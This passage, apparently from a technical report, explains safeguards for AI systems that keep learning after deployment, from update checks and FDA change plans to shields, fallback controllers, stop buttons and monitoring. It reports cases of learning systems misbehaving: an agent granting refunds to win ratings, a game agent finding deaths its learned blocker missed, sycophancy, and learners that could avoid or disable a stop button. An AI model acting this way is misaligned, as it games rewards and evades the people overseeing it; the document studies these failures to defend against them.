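The hospital can keep the learning automatic by letting a program release versions that stay within preset limits and having a person decide on the rest. Whether a program or a person approves a release, the learning system must not be able to change how its versions are checked. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "protected verification layer" for programs that modify themselves. No learned change can alter the layer's evaluator, access to test data, acceptance rule or record of past tests.

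### Checking memory and tools

An agent may store dozens of notes a day, and each may look harmless by itself. New notes can wait in a holding area that the live agent cannot read. Testers then have to run the agent with the whole proposed memory, including on requests it should refuse. A test of the weights alone would have missed SE-Agent's drop in refusals, which came entirely from its stored strategies. A program can probably approve notes about facts, such as a date format, but a person should decide on notes about what the agent is allowed to do.

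Tools are programs, so the usual software checks apply. An automatic scanner looks for known dangers, the tool runs in an isolated environment with no access to real files, and a programmer reviews any tool that can delete data, spend money or send messages. The agent shouldn't approve its own tools, because the models that Shao and colleagues tested often accepted malicious code. An approved tool can carry a digital fingerprint, so that any later edit triggers a new check.

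### Going back to an earlier version

Weights are the easiest part to roll back, since the hospital can restore them from a file. It also restores the alert threshold and the code that prepares the readings, because an alert depends on all three. If the fault came from bad records, the hospital also has to suspend learning and return those records to quarantine, or the alarm will learn the fault again on Sunday.

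Memory is harder to roll back because it contains things that people still need. If staff restore Monday's copy on Thursday, they remove a poisoned note but also lose three days of correct ones, which might include a patient's newly discovered allergy. If they delete only the poisoned note, they leave behind any later notes the agent based on it. A log can solve this if it records which task each note came from and which earlier notes the agent had read at the time. Staff can then remove the bad note and the later notes based on it.

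Restoring an old version of a tool is easy, but it doesn't undo what the newer version did, such as deleting files or sending messages. Other tools may also rely on the newer version. The safest practice is to save weights, memory, tools and workflow together under one version number, because nobody has tested last month's model with this week's tools.

### How many harm-free cases are enough?

Suppose the hospital decides that the alarm may miss at most 5 cases of sepsis per 1,000 patients. In a test on 1,000 patients, the new version misses 4. That is below the limit, but a version that misses 6 or 7 per 1,000 on average could easily miss only 4 in one test by luck.

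A safer rule uses an upper confidence bound, a figure that testers calculate from the results so that it will lie above the true risk in at least 95% of such tests. If U is the bound and L is the limit, the rule is:

release only if U < L

With 4 misses among 1,000 patients, the bound U is about 9.2 per 1,000, so the version fails. If it kept missing 4 per 1,000, the hospital would need about 14,000 patients, or 14 weeks of admissions, to bring U below 5 per 1,000.

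When testers see no harm at all, the bound has a simple form. If each case carries a probability p of harm, the chance that n cases all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A limit of 1 harm in 1,000 cases therefore requires about 3,000 harm-free cases. A single harm raises the requirement to about 4,700.

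The sepsis alarm learns every week, but the hospital takes three weeks to admit 3,000 patients. By the time staff had enough evidence about one version, three newer versions would have replaced it. Measuring the share of sepsis cases the alarm misses is even harder, because only 20 patients a week develop sepsis. Even if the alarm caught all 20, the rule of three would show only that it misses less than about 15% of sepsis cases. A hospital this size therefore can't update the alarm every week and also have strong evidence from new patients about each version.

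The calculation also assumes that the test cases are independent, that they resemble future patients, and that someone would have noticed any harm. If harm goes unrecorded, testing more cases does not correct for it.

### Rare mistakes across many updates

A check that looks strict for one update can be too weak for a year of them. Suppose a system updates every five hours, the fastest pace that Cursor reported, which makes about 1,750 updates a year. If 2% of the updates are harmful and 5% of those pass the check, then

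1,750 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1.75

so one or two harmful updates go live in a typical year. The chance of at least one is about 83%. With weekly updates and the same error rates, the hospital would expect one roughly every 19 years. These error rates are invented, but the multiplication applies to any check that sometimes makes mistakes.

Wu and colleagues address this with a single error budget for the whole series of updates. Their starting point is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It was a program that would rewrite itself only after formally proving that the change was useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data, so Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. The tester fixes the total probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement, for example 5%, and gives test number k this share of it:

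0.05 / (k(k + 1))

The first test may wrongly accept a change 2.5% of the time, the second 0.83% and the hundredth 0.0005%. These rates never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow.

In one simulation, a program for calculating integrals received proposed changes to its settings over 40 rounds. When the only check was a quick test on eight pairs of results, 76.5% of the 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that brought no improvement.

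Under this budget, later updates need more evidence. Wu and colleagues give a conservative formula for the number of test cases. For an 80% chance of accepting an update that really is better by 5 percentage points, the team needs about 8,100 cases for the first update and about 18,200 for the hundredth. The guarantee holds only while the measure and the mix of cases stay the same. The demonstration on a real learning system is small so far, with the check accepting one version of an image classifier and rejecting the next.

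### Small declines that add up

An update that may be slightly less accurate is often worth accepting, perhaps because it is faster or because so small a difference is hard to measure. But if each update may be 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before, the system may be 10 points worse after 100 updates, even though every update passed. Biostatisticians call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last.

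In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a series of model updates. They judged each model by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). A new model passed if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. Each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the measures alternating between updates. If every proposal passes, eight updates lower both measures by 5 points. Under a policy that compared each model only with the last approved one, both measures ended significantly below where they had started.

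Comparing every update with a fixed reference version, usually the original, stops the system from falling far below its starting point but doesn't protect later improvements. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Among the policies with a real test, comparing only with the original gave the worst results, about as bad as approving everything. Once the system had improved, a model much worse than the current one could still beat the original.

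The better policies that Feng and colleagues tested require a new model to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. In the simulations, these policies controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful changes. The FDA similarly recommends testing an update against both the original device and the last modified version.

The hospital also has to run the reference version on the same recent patients as the new one. If it compared this month's results with the original's from last year, it could mistake a change in the patients for a change in the alarm. Changing conditions also weaken the statistical guarantees. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier methods control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that if the ranking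 of the models keeps changing, it is difficult even to define a wrong approval.

### Why a test set wears out

Reusing the same labelled test cases for every update saves money, but it can make chance differences look like progress. Suppose 100 versions are all 90% accurate and the hospital tests each on the same 1,000 cases. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best will score about 92.4% by chance, and choosing it will not improve accuracy. If the next version starts from the winner, the system gradually learns the peculiarities of those 1,000 cases.

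This can happen even if the cases never enter the training data, because each result reveals a little about them to the developers or the learning procedure. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) describes ways to limit this problem. The tester can report only whether a version passed, and can tighten the pass mark to allow for every path the developers might have taken in response to earlier results. Successive versions are usually similar, so their test results are highly correlated, and the paper's procedures use this correlation to avoid being stricter than necessary.

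The cleanest solution is for the hospital to freeze a new version and test it only on patients admitted afterwards, because neither the developers nor the alarm could have learned from them. This is slow for the reasons given above, so a practical compromise is to discard poor versions quickly with an old test set and test on new patients only for the final decision.

### Learning algorithms with a built-in safety test

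Designers can build a check into the learning algorithm instead of adding one after learning. The best-known early approach is the "Seldonian" framework, which Philip Thomas and colleagues published in 2019. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), the earlier preprint, gives an example from digital marketing. The user chooses a minimum level of performance and a probability, δ (delta), and the algorithm must return a policy that reaches the minimum with probability at least 1 − δ.

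A typical Seldonian algorithm works in three steps:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to find a promising candidate.
3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's unsafe behaviour. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of the candidate.

The ability to return nothing is important because an ordinary learning algorithm always produces a model, even when there is too little data to show that any model is safe. For the sepsis alarm, "no solution found" would mean keeping last week's version.

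*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same three steps to language models. The basic guarantee covers only one run of the algorithm. If δ is 5% and a system runs the algorithm every week, the chance of at least one error grows over time. Reusing the second part of the data also makes it a less reliable check.

More recent methods try to cover the whole series. Wu and colleagues describe their own error budget and two other methods, both from 2026. SEA, released in July, combines a fixed budget with a complete agent and lets testers check the results at any time without invalidating them. Its author does not prove that the combination remains safe when the system's own changes alter the data it encounters. Safe Harness, released in September, distinguishes between two reasons a system may stop improving: it may no longer be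 generating good changes, or it may lack the data to show that they are good.

### The FDA's change plans

A manufacturer that wants to significantly change an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. In 2022 Congress approved an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, it can later make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, reissued in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers do not have to use a plan.

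A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states how often changes will happen, whether software or people will install them, and whether all devices will change in the same way or each hospital's will adapt to its own patients.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set in advance, install the update and inform users.
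- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together, and compares the modified device with the original.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples, similar to the sepsis alarm, is an intensive-care alarm that detects when a patient is becoming unstable. Its manufacturer has a plan to retrain it on more data. Under the plan, the new version must give significantly fewer false alarms than the original, and its sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original's. If it passes, the manufacturer records the change, tells users and releases it. If the manufacturer wants to claim that the retrained alarm can also predict instability before it begins, it has to apply again, because the plan contains no test of that ability. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a manufacturer that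 departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally.

Plans can in principle cover systems that learn continuously. The FDA says it will consider updates that software installs automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go. In November 2024, however, FDA official Jessica Paulsen told an advisory committee that the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported.

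This still appears to be true in late 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), published in June, counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices and mentions no adaptive ones. It describes a review system based on the assumption that a device will stay largely the same. The FDA published further case examples of change plans in October, according to its *CDRH New* (2026), but these were also hypothetical.

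Even for locked models, few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one (5.4%). The share may be rising, as the consultancy Innolitics, in *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), found references to plans in 12 of 86 authorisations from April to June 2026 (14%). The EU has its own rules on changes that a provider determines in advance.

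### Can anyone approve what a system has not yet learned?

In a change plan, the manufacturer describes changes before they happen, but people let a system learn in use partly because they don't know what it will need to learn. Kim (2026), a legal scholar, argues that the theory of equivalence behind device regulation is fundamentally incompatible with machine learning, and that treating medical AI as a device is a mistake. Paulsen's experience at the FDA partly supports this concern. Al-Faruque (2025), in *PCCPs*, quotes her as saying that "high-level exploratory types of changes" can be very difficult for reviewers to evaluate.

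The objection is weaker than it looks for a system like the sepsis alarm. The alarm produces one number per patient, and its main errors are missed cases and false alarms. The hospital can measure both for any version, whatever that version has learned, so reviewers don't have to predict the alarm's future weights. Feng and colleagues draw a parallel with drugs, which regulators judge mainly by whether they are safe and effective, even when nobody completely understands how they work.

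The objection is much stronger for systems that can do many things, because nobody can list all the harms to test for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, and a change plan built on the same tests would have approved the update. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA acknowledged a related difficulty in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. The agency said that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for its usual testing to be practical. It is considering assessments modelled loosely on how doctors qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. These might cover more of that range, but they will still go out of date if the system keeps learning.

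A plan can also include a test for unexpected changes. The hospital could measure the share of patients who would get a different decision from the new version than from the reference version, and send the update to a doctor if that share exceeded, say, 2%, even if the error rates were within their limits. This wouldn't show whether the change was good or bad, and a harmful change affecting very few patients could still get through. But a person would review the update if the alarm had learned something large that the people who wrote the plan did not expect.

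## What can stop a harmful action, whatever the system has learned?

Every update check lets some harmful updates through, so a system that learns in use also needs limits that hold whatever it learns. The simplest are fixed restrictions outside the learned part. For example, Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that learned to give refunds to get good ratings. If a separate payment program had rejected every refund above £50 that lacked a manager's signature, the agent could still have learned this, but each bad refund would have cost at most £50.

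A fixed cap is not enough when the safety of an action depends on the situation. Opening a valve may be harmless when a tank is half empty but cause a flood when the tank is full. A shield handles these cases by checking each action against the current situation before the action takes effect.

### How a shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, designed shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learning controller opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The shield takes four steps:

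1. Designers write the safety rule. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear.
2. They model the environment. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The model leaves out heating costs because the rule does not involve them.
3. A program works out the safe actions. It treats the problem as a game against an opponent who controls the flows and always picks the worst ones the model allows. An action counts as safe only if the controller can go on obeying the rule for ever afterwards, whatever the opponent does.
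4. While the tank runs, the shield blocks unsafe actions. It can offer the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the learner choose freely and replace any unsafe choice.

The resulting shield never lets the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank. For a similar reason, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. A simpler device that acted only at 99 litres would be too late.

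This game had 602 possible situations, and computing the shield took less than a second. The computation doesn't involve the learner, so it is the same whether the learner is a small table or an enormous neural network. That makes shields attractive for self-learning systems, because updating the learner doesn't change the shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on simulated robots, a simulated car, a submarine video game and the tank. The shielded learners followed their safety rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training. The shield also sped up learning in most tests. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that computes a shield once, before training, and doesn't require the user to write the model by hand.

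The shield has to stay on after training. When it replaces an unsafe action, designers can either penalise the learner for its choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. The second method gives the learner no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions. Penalties discourage unsafe choices but don't guarantee that the learner will stop making them. A system that has never acted unsafely while shielded may therefore become dangerous once someone removes the shield.

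### A robot that can always stop

Suppose a warehouse robot learns its own routes. Nobody can predict which aisles it will use next month, but its shield needs only one rule, which is that the robot must be able to stop before it reaches a person. The distance it needs is

D = vt + v²/(2a) + w(t + v/a) + m

Here v is the robot's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, a is the rate at which the brakes slow the robot, w is the speed of a person walking towards it, and m is a margin for measurement error. The first two terms give the distance the robot covers before and during braking, and the third gives the distance the person walks in that time. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, takes w to be 1.6 metres per second, a figure from a safety standard.

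With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a braking rate of 2 m/s², a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 0.4 metres before the brakes act and 1 metre while braking. Stopping takes 1.2 seconds, during which the person walks 1.92 metres. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs a gap of about 3.5 metres. On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, it needs much more.

| Robot's speed | Distance needed, dry floor | Distance needed, wet floor |
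|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.1 m | 1.5 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.8 m | 2.8 m |
| 2 m/s | 3.5 m | 6.1 m |

If the nearest person is 3 metres away on a dry floor and the learned planner requests 2 m/s, the shield cuts the speed to 1.7 m/s, the highest safe speed at that distance. The shield lowers the limit as the person comes closer, and at about half a metre the robot has to stand still, so a badly learned route through a crowded aisle slows the robot but does not make it dangerous.

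The rule covers only people the sensors can detect. Someone may step out from behind a shelf one metre ahead, so the shield has to treat every blind corner as if a person were about to appear. This slows the system at every corner, even though usually nobody is there.

### A simple controller in reserve

A shield corrects single actions, but engineers can also have a second controller take over completely when the learned one stops working safely. Lui Sha described the best-known version of this design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. According to *GURU* (2026), engineers have since used the design in aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

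*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture's three parts: a high-performance controller that need not be trusted, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Simplex was originally meant for testing new controllers on safety-critical equipment and for updating control software while it was running, which is close to what a self-learning system does all the time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than proving that it is safe.

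Nesti and colleagues built a four-wheeled rover on this pattern. A neural network drove it along a corridor, and a laser scanner measured the distance to obstacles. The monitor divided the space ahead into zones. It limited the rover to 1.5 m/s when an obstacle was in the outermost zone and to 1 m/s when one was in the next. If an obstacle was in the innermost zone, the monitor stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. The team set the zones by experiment because the wheels slid on the smooth floor. They then confirmed that the rover stopped in time when it drove at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

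The limits at the sides were weaker. Wide side zones would have caused constant false stops in a corridor two metres across, so the team made them narrow and relied partly on the network being unable to request more than 1 m/s. That cap is in the untrusted part of the system, so if a later update raised it, the side zones might be too narrow.

The safe part also has to be separate from the part that learns, and different from it. On the rover, the network and the safety functions ran on the same chip but in two isolated software environments. The safety functions had no internet connection and didn't use the camera. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that traditional backup copies remain vulnerable to design faults they share, so the backup needs a different algorithm or a different kind of sensor. Last week's version of the sepsis alarm would be a poor fallback because it may share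 this week's faults. Scoring patients by hand is slower but fails in different ways.

### When the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee holds only while the real environment behaves as the model allows. Suppose a repair to the pipes lets 3 litres a second into the water tank instead of 2. The shield still allows the valve to open at 93 litres, but three seconds of flow now add 9 litres, and the tank overflows. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their game, the controller wins automatically whenever the environment does something the model rules out, so the guarantee no longer applies from then on.

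Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a safety monitor on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The monitor predicted where the robot would be one control step (50 milliseconds) ahead, and switched to a backup controller if the backup might not be able to recover from there. To test the monitor, the team made the main controller steer the wrong way.

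In 4,000 simulated runs with a one-step look-ahead, using the same equations as the safety calculations, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. With the same look-ahead, the real robot's largest deviations were between 5 and 11 metres. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip. A more realistic simulation suggested looking ten steps ahead, but the real robot still broke the limit slightly in two of nine test settings. With fifteen steps, it stayed within 0.7 metres in all nine.

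The longer look-ahead came from trial runs rather than the proof, so the assurance is now only as reliable as those runs. It did work in a more natural test. A neural network trained on human driving steered the robot round an urban track three times, and the robot never strayed more than 0.42 metres.

Designers often have to estimate the probabilities in the environment from data. If an action has caused no accident in ten tries, the obvious estimate of its risk is zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 31%. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields that assume the worst probabilities within such intervals. In their simulated tests, shields based on simple estimates often missed the required level of safety when data were limited, while the cautious shields met it.

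With little data, agents using the cautious shields earned less reward, and in one game the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The method also assumes that the environment stays the same while designers collect samples. If the environment changes, they need new samples and a new shield.

### When nobody can write the rule

A shield needs a rule that a program can check at the moment of action. A program can check "stop before reaching a person" or "sound the alarm if blood pressure falls below a set value", but not "do not flatter users", because nobody can define flattery precisely enough for a program to recognise all of it and nothing else. To a lesser extent, the sepsis alarm's shield also misses cases. It protects patients whose blood pressure has already dropped, but not the patients the hospital bought a learning alarm to catch, whose sepsis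 first shows up in a subtle combination of readings.

When a rule can't be checked, designers can sometimes replace it with a checkable one that covers part of the harm. The £50 limit reduces the loss from unfair refunds, even though it doesn't distinguish them from fair ones. These substitutes work best for harms that involve a physical quantity, an amount of money or access to a file. They are much weaker for harm done through advice or persuasion, where most of the protection has to come from people or from tests before release.

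### How people can intervene

People can intervene in four main ways, and what happens if nobody responds is different for each.

| Form | What happens if nobody responds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | The action does not happen | An agent prepares a large refund and waits for a manager |
| Veto during the action | The action goes ahead | A supervisor sees the robot's planned route on a screen and can cancel it |
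| Stop | The system carries on | A worker presses the red button on the robot |
| Handover to a fallback | The learning system stays in charge, unless a monitor switches automatically | The senior nurse turns off the sepsis alarm and the ward scores patients by hand |

Approval is the safest of these when the person is busy or absent, but it is practical only for actions that are rare and can wait. A veto lets work continue, but it protects people only if the overseer has time to notice the problem, decide and act before the harm occurs. Fast systems do not leave enough time for this. If a worker takes 1.5 seconds to press the red button, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 3 metres before its brakes receive the signal.

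It therefore makes sense to use the shield for fast harms that designers can define, and human intervention for slower harms and those that no rule covers. The warehouse supervisor can't prevent a collision, but can notice over an afternoon that the robot has begun to block a fire exit.

### What a safe stop needs

Some laws require a means of stopping the system, but a safe stop needs more than a button. The signal has to reach the brakes or the network connection without passing through the learned component, where a fault could block it. The stop should also halt learning and cancel queued actions. The system should then stay off until someone has found out what happened, as with the rover that waited for a person's acknowledgement. Stopping doesn't remove the fault, so staff may also need to roll the system back before restarting it.

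The designers also have to decide what state the system should stop in. A robot that brakes in a doorway may trap people behind it. A software agent that stops halfway through moving files may leave some in neither place, so it needs a way to finish or reverse the step. Learning can also make an old stopping procedure unsafe. If the robot has learned to carry taller stacks of boxes, the hard braking that was safe in last year's tests may now topple the load, so staff should repeat the stopping test with the current version.

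Some systems are dangerous to stop. An aircraft can't switch off its flight control in the air, and a ward that silences its sepsis alarm without a replacement will miss patients with sepsis. These systems need a fallback that keeps the essential function going.

The second machine that Nesti and colleagues built was a pendulum that had to balance upright on a moving arm, so cutting the power would have made it fall. As a fallback, the monitor switched to a simple balancing controller after a hard push, while the pendulum was still within the range from which that controller could recover, called the region of attraction. The monitor has to switch while the situation still looks manageable, because once the pendulum is falling it is too late. The learned controller took over again only when the pendulum was close to upright, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

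The machine needed a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest full cycle through the neural network took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the limit. The team estimated the safe range from an approximate model, then varied the model's values by 5% and found no point where the estimate was too generous. They note that such sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

Loosely speaking, a ward also has a region of attraction. Scoring patients by hand works if enough nurses are on duty, they still know the method, and few patients are deteriorating unnoticed. A hospital that discovers a fault at three in the morning, with half its usual staff, may be outside that region. The safety officer should decide beforehand how many nurses are needed to switch to hand scoring and where they will come from.

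### When an intervention becomes training data

Unlike a locked model, a system that learns in use may learn from being stopped, sometimes in an unwelcome way. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and brings it indoors, so it receives no reward for that trip. The average reward for carrying a box falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside and neglect the more important job, although the person only wanted to keep it dry.

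By the same process, a robot could learn to avoid places where people can reach its stop button, or to disable the button. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data does not reliably fix this. In this example, it would leave the robot with records only of fine weather.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible when it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody interrupted it again, however often people have interrupted it before. Such a learner has no reason to avoid interruptions or to seek them out. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the learner's own choice of action, rather than as an event in its surroundings. Whether this works depends on how the algorithm learns.

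Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of values, Q(s, a), that estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, they move the old value towards a target:

Q-learning: target = r + γ × (value of the best action in the next situation)

Sarsa: target = r + γ × (value of the action actually taken in the next situation)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

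The example in Orseau and Armstrong's proof shows the difference. A learner can do a steady task with a reward of 0.9 per step or a better one with a reward of 1 per step, and γ is 0.5. The steady task is worth 1.8 if done forever, and the better task is worth 2. But the better task takes the learner through a place where people can interrupt it by forcing an action that has no reward. In that place, the best action is worth 2 and the forced action is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

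Suppose the learner starts the better job, earns 1, arrives in that place and has to take the forced action. The target for starting the better job is then:

- 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 under Q-learning
- 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 under Sarsa

Q-learning gives the forced action a low value but does not lower the value of the decision that led there, because a better action was available. Sarsa does lower it. If people interrupt half the time, Sarsa's average target for that decision is 1.75, below the steady job's 1.8, so the Sarsa learner switches to the steady job and never goes near the place where people could interrupt it.

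"Safe Sarsa" makes a small repair, using an action drawn from the learner's own policy in the update instead of the one that the interruption forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised learner that no real computer could run. They offer this as a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down.

### What the proof assumes

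The result for Q-learning requires a fixed environment with a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and a learner that never stops trying every action in every situation. It applies only in the long run and does not bound the bias before then. A system that learns in use because its conditions keep changing may never reach that long run. The designers must also have chosen the right reward, because a safely interruptible learner with a bad reward will return to its harmful behaviour as soon as the interruption ends.

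Because the learner has to keep exploring, the proof also requires it to ignore some presses of the emergency stop button, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong give for this probability, with its constant set to 1, the learner would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. A smaller constant reduces this share but slows exploration. No factory would accept a stop button that sometimes fails by design, so engineers would make it work every time, and the proof would then no longer apply.

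The result does not carry over to every learning method either. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, notes that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of keeping a table of values, are not safely interruptible unless modified, though a simple change is sometimes enough. Developers widely use these methods to train language models. Orseau and Armstrong also left open how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as a nightly shutdown, where the system should finish or hand over its work beforehand.

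The Q-learning remedy would not help the sepsis alarm, because the intervention changes the patient's outcome rather than the alarm's action. Both kinds of system still need a log of every override, veto and stop.

### Learning from a person's blocks

Human interventions can also be used to train a program that takes over the blocking. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a learning agent play a slowed-down video game for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that would have led to a "catastrophe", which the researchers defined separately for each game. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

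In two of the three games, Pong and Space Invaders, the agent played well and caused no catastrophes. The Pong blocker also worked on other agents, including one that the researchers had rewarded for causing the catastrophe. In all three games, a last-moment change of action could avert the catastrophes, so the results don't extend to mistakes that become irreversible long before anyone can see them.

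The third game, Road Runner, was harder. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level, so training rewarded it for finding deaths that the blocker did not recognise. After 16 million frames it found one by running to the top right corner of the screen, which looked unlike the blocker's training examples, and waiting there for its pursuer. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the person's recorded decisions and retrained the blocker. Deaths fell to a fiftieth of the rate without any oversight, but the agent still died on average once every 10,000 frames.

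In the same study, some agents were penalized heavily for catastrophes but not blocked, and they never stopped causing them. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe that the blocker then prevented. The rate was 0.012 per game while the agent went on learning. It fell to 0.003 when they turned learning off, and to zero when they also removed the randomness from the agent's choices. The agent kept forgetting the danger because it no longer experienced catastrophes. This is good evidence, although from a simple game, for leaving the block in place permanently on systems that never stop learning.

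The labour is the main obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as

time = seconds per decision × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. It took so little time because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. An agent that had already learned to avoid most of them would attempt one in about 100,000 observations, and the same training would take 110 days of continuous watching. For a more complex game, the estimate is at least a year. A blocker therefore takes longer to train on a system that is already fairly safe than on a clumsy one. At the hospital, where the alarm misses about four cases a week, collecting 120 examples would take 30 weeks, and the alarm would have updated itself 30 times by then.

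Researchers have since tried to make each intervention more useful for training. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a method in which a program trained on human judgements detects unsafe situations and hands control to a safe policy learned from human demonstrations. The main system then trains on what the safe policy did, so each intervention also gives it an example of a better action.

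Other methods replace the person watching with a learned estimate of danger. *ProSh* (2025) needs no explicit model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on how accurate the learned estimate is, and its theory mainly covers environments without chance events. *RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible and uses it to replace risky actions. These methods could save months of human labour, but they lack the main advantage of the water tank's shield, which is that it stayed the same whatever the controller learned. If the protective part also keeps learning in use, each new version of it needs its own update check.

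## What should be measured to know how dangerous the system is today?

Shields cover only harms that someone could define in advance, and update checks let some bad versions through. To find the remaining harm, an organisation has to keep measuring what happens while the system runs. Few do so systematically. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

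Stanford Health Care is an exception. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's monitoring plans, which state what staff will measure, when they will review it, who must act if it changes and what that person must do. The plans cover whether a system is running properly, is accurate and still benefits patients and clinicians.

### Building a metric

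For the sepsis alarm, the hospital could build each metric in six steps:

1. Name the harm. "A patient with sepsis is treated late because the alarm stayed silent" is specific enough to count, but "poor performance" is not.
2. Choose an event that staff can find in the records, such as a sepsis diagnosis with no earlier alert.
3. Define which patients count, and over what period.
4. Set a limit.
5. Attach an action to the limit, with a named person to carry it out.
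6. Record who may change any of this.

The third step is easy to get wrong. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. On the developer's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases from the evaluation. The researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of the remaining cases. If none of the excluded patients had a useful alert, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there (0.7 × 0.6).

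A limit also needs a reason, and the ward's record from before it had the alarm is a good place to start. If nurses scoring patients by hand missed 7 cases per 1,000 patients, an alarm that misses 8 is worse than no alarm, and the limit should be well below 7.

The hospital might settle on these four metrics:

| Metric | What staff count | Period | Limit | If the alarm crosses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
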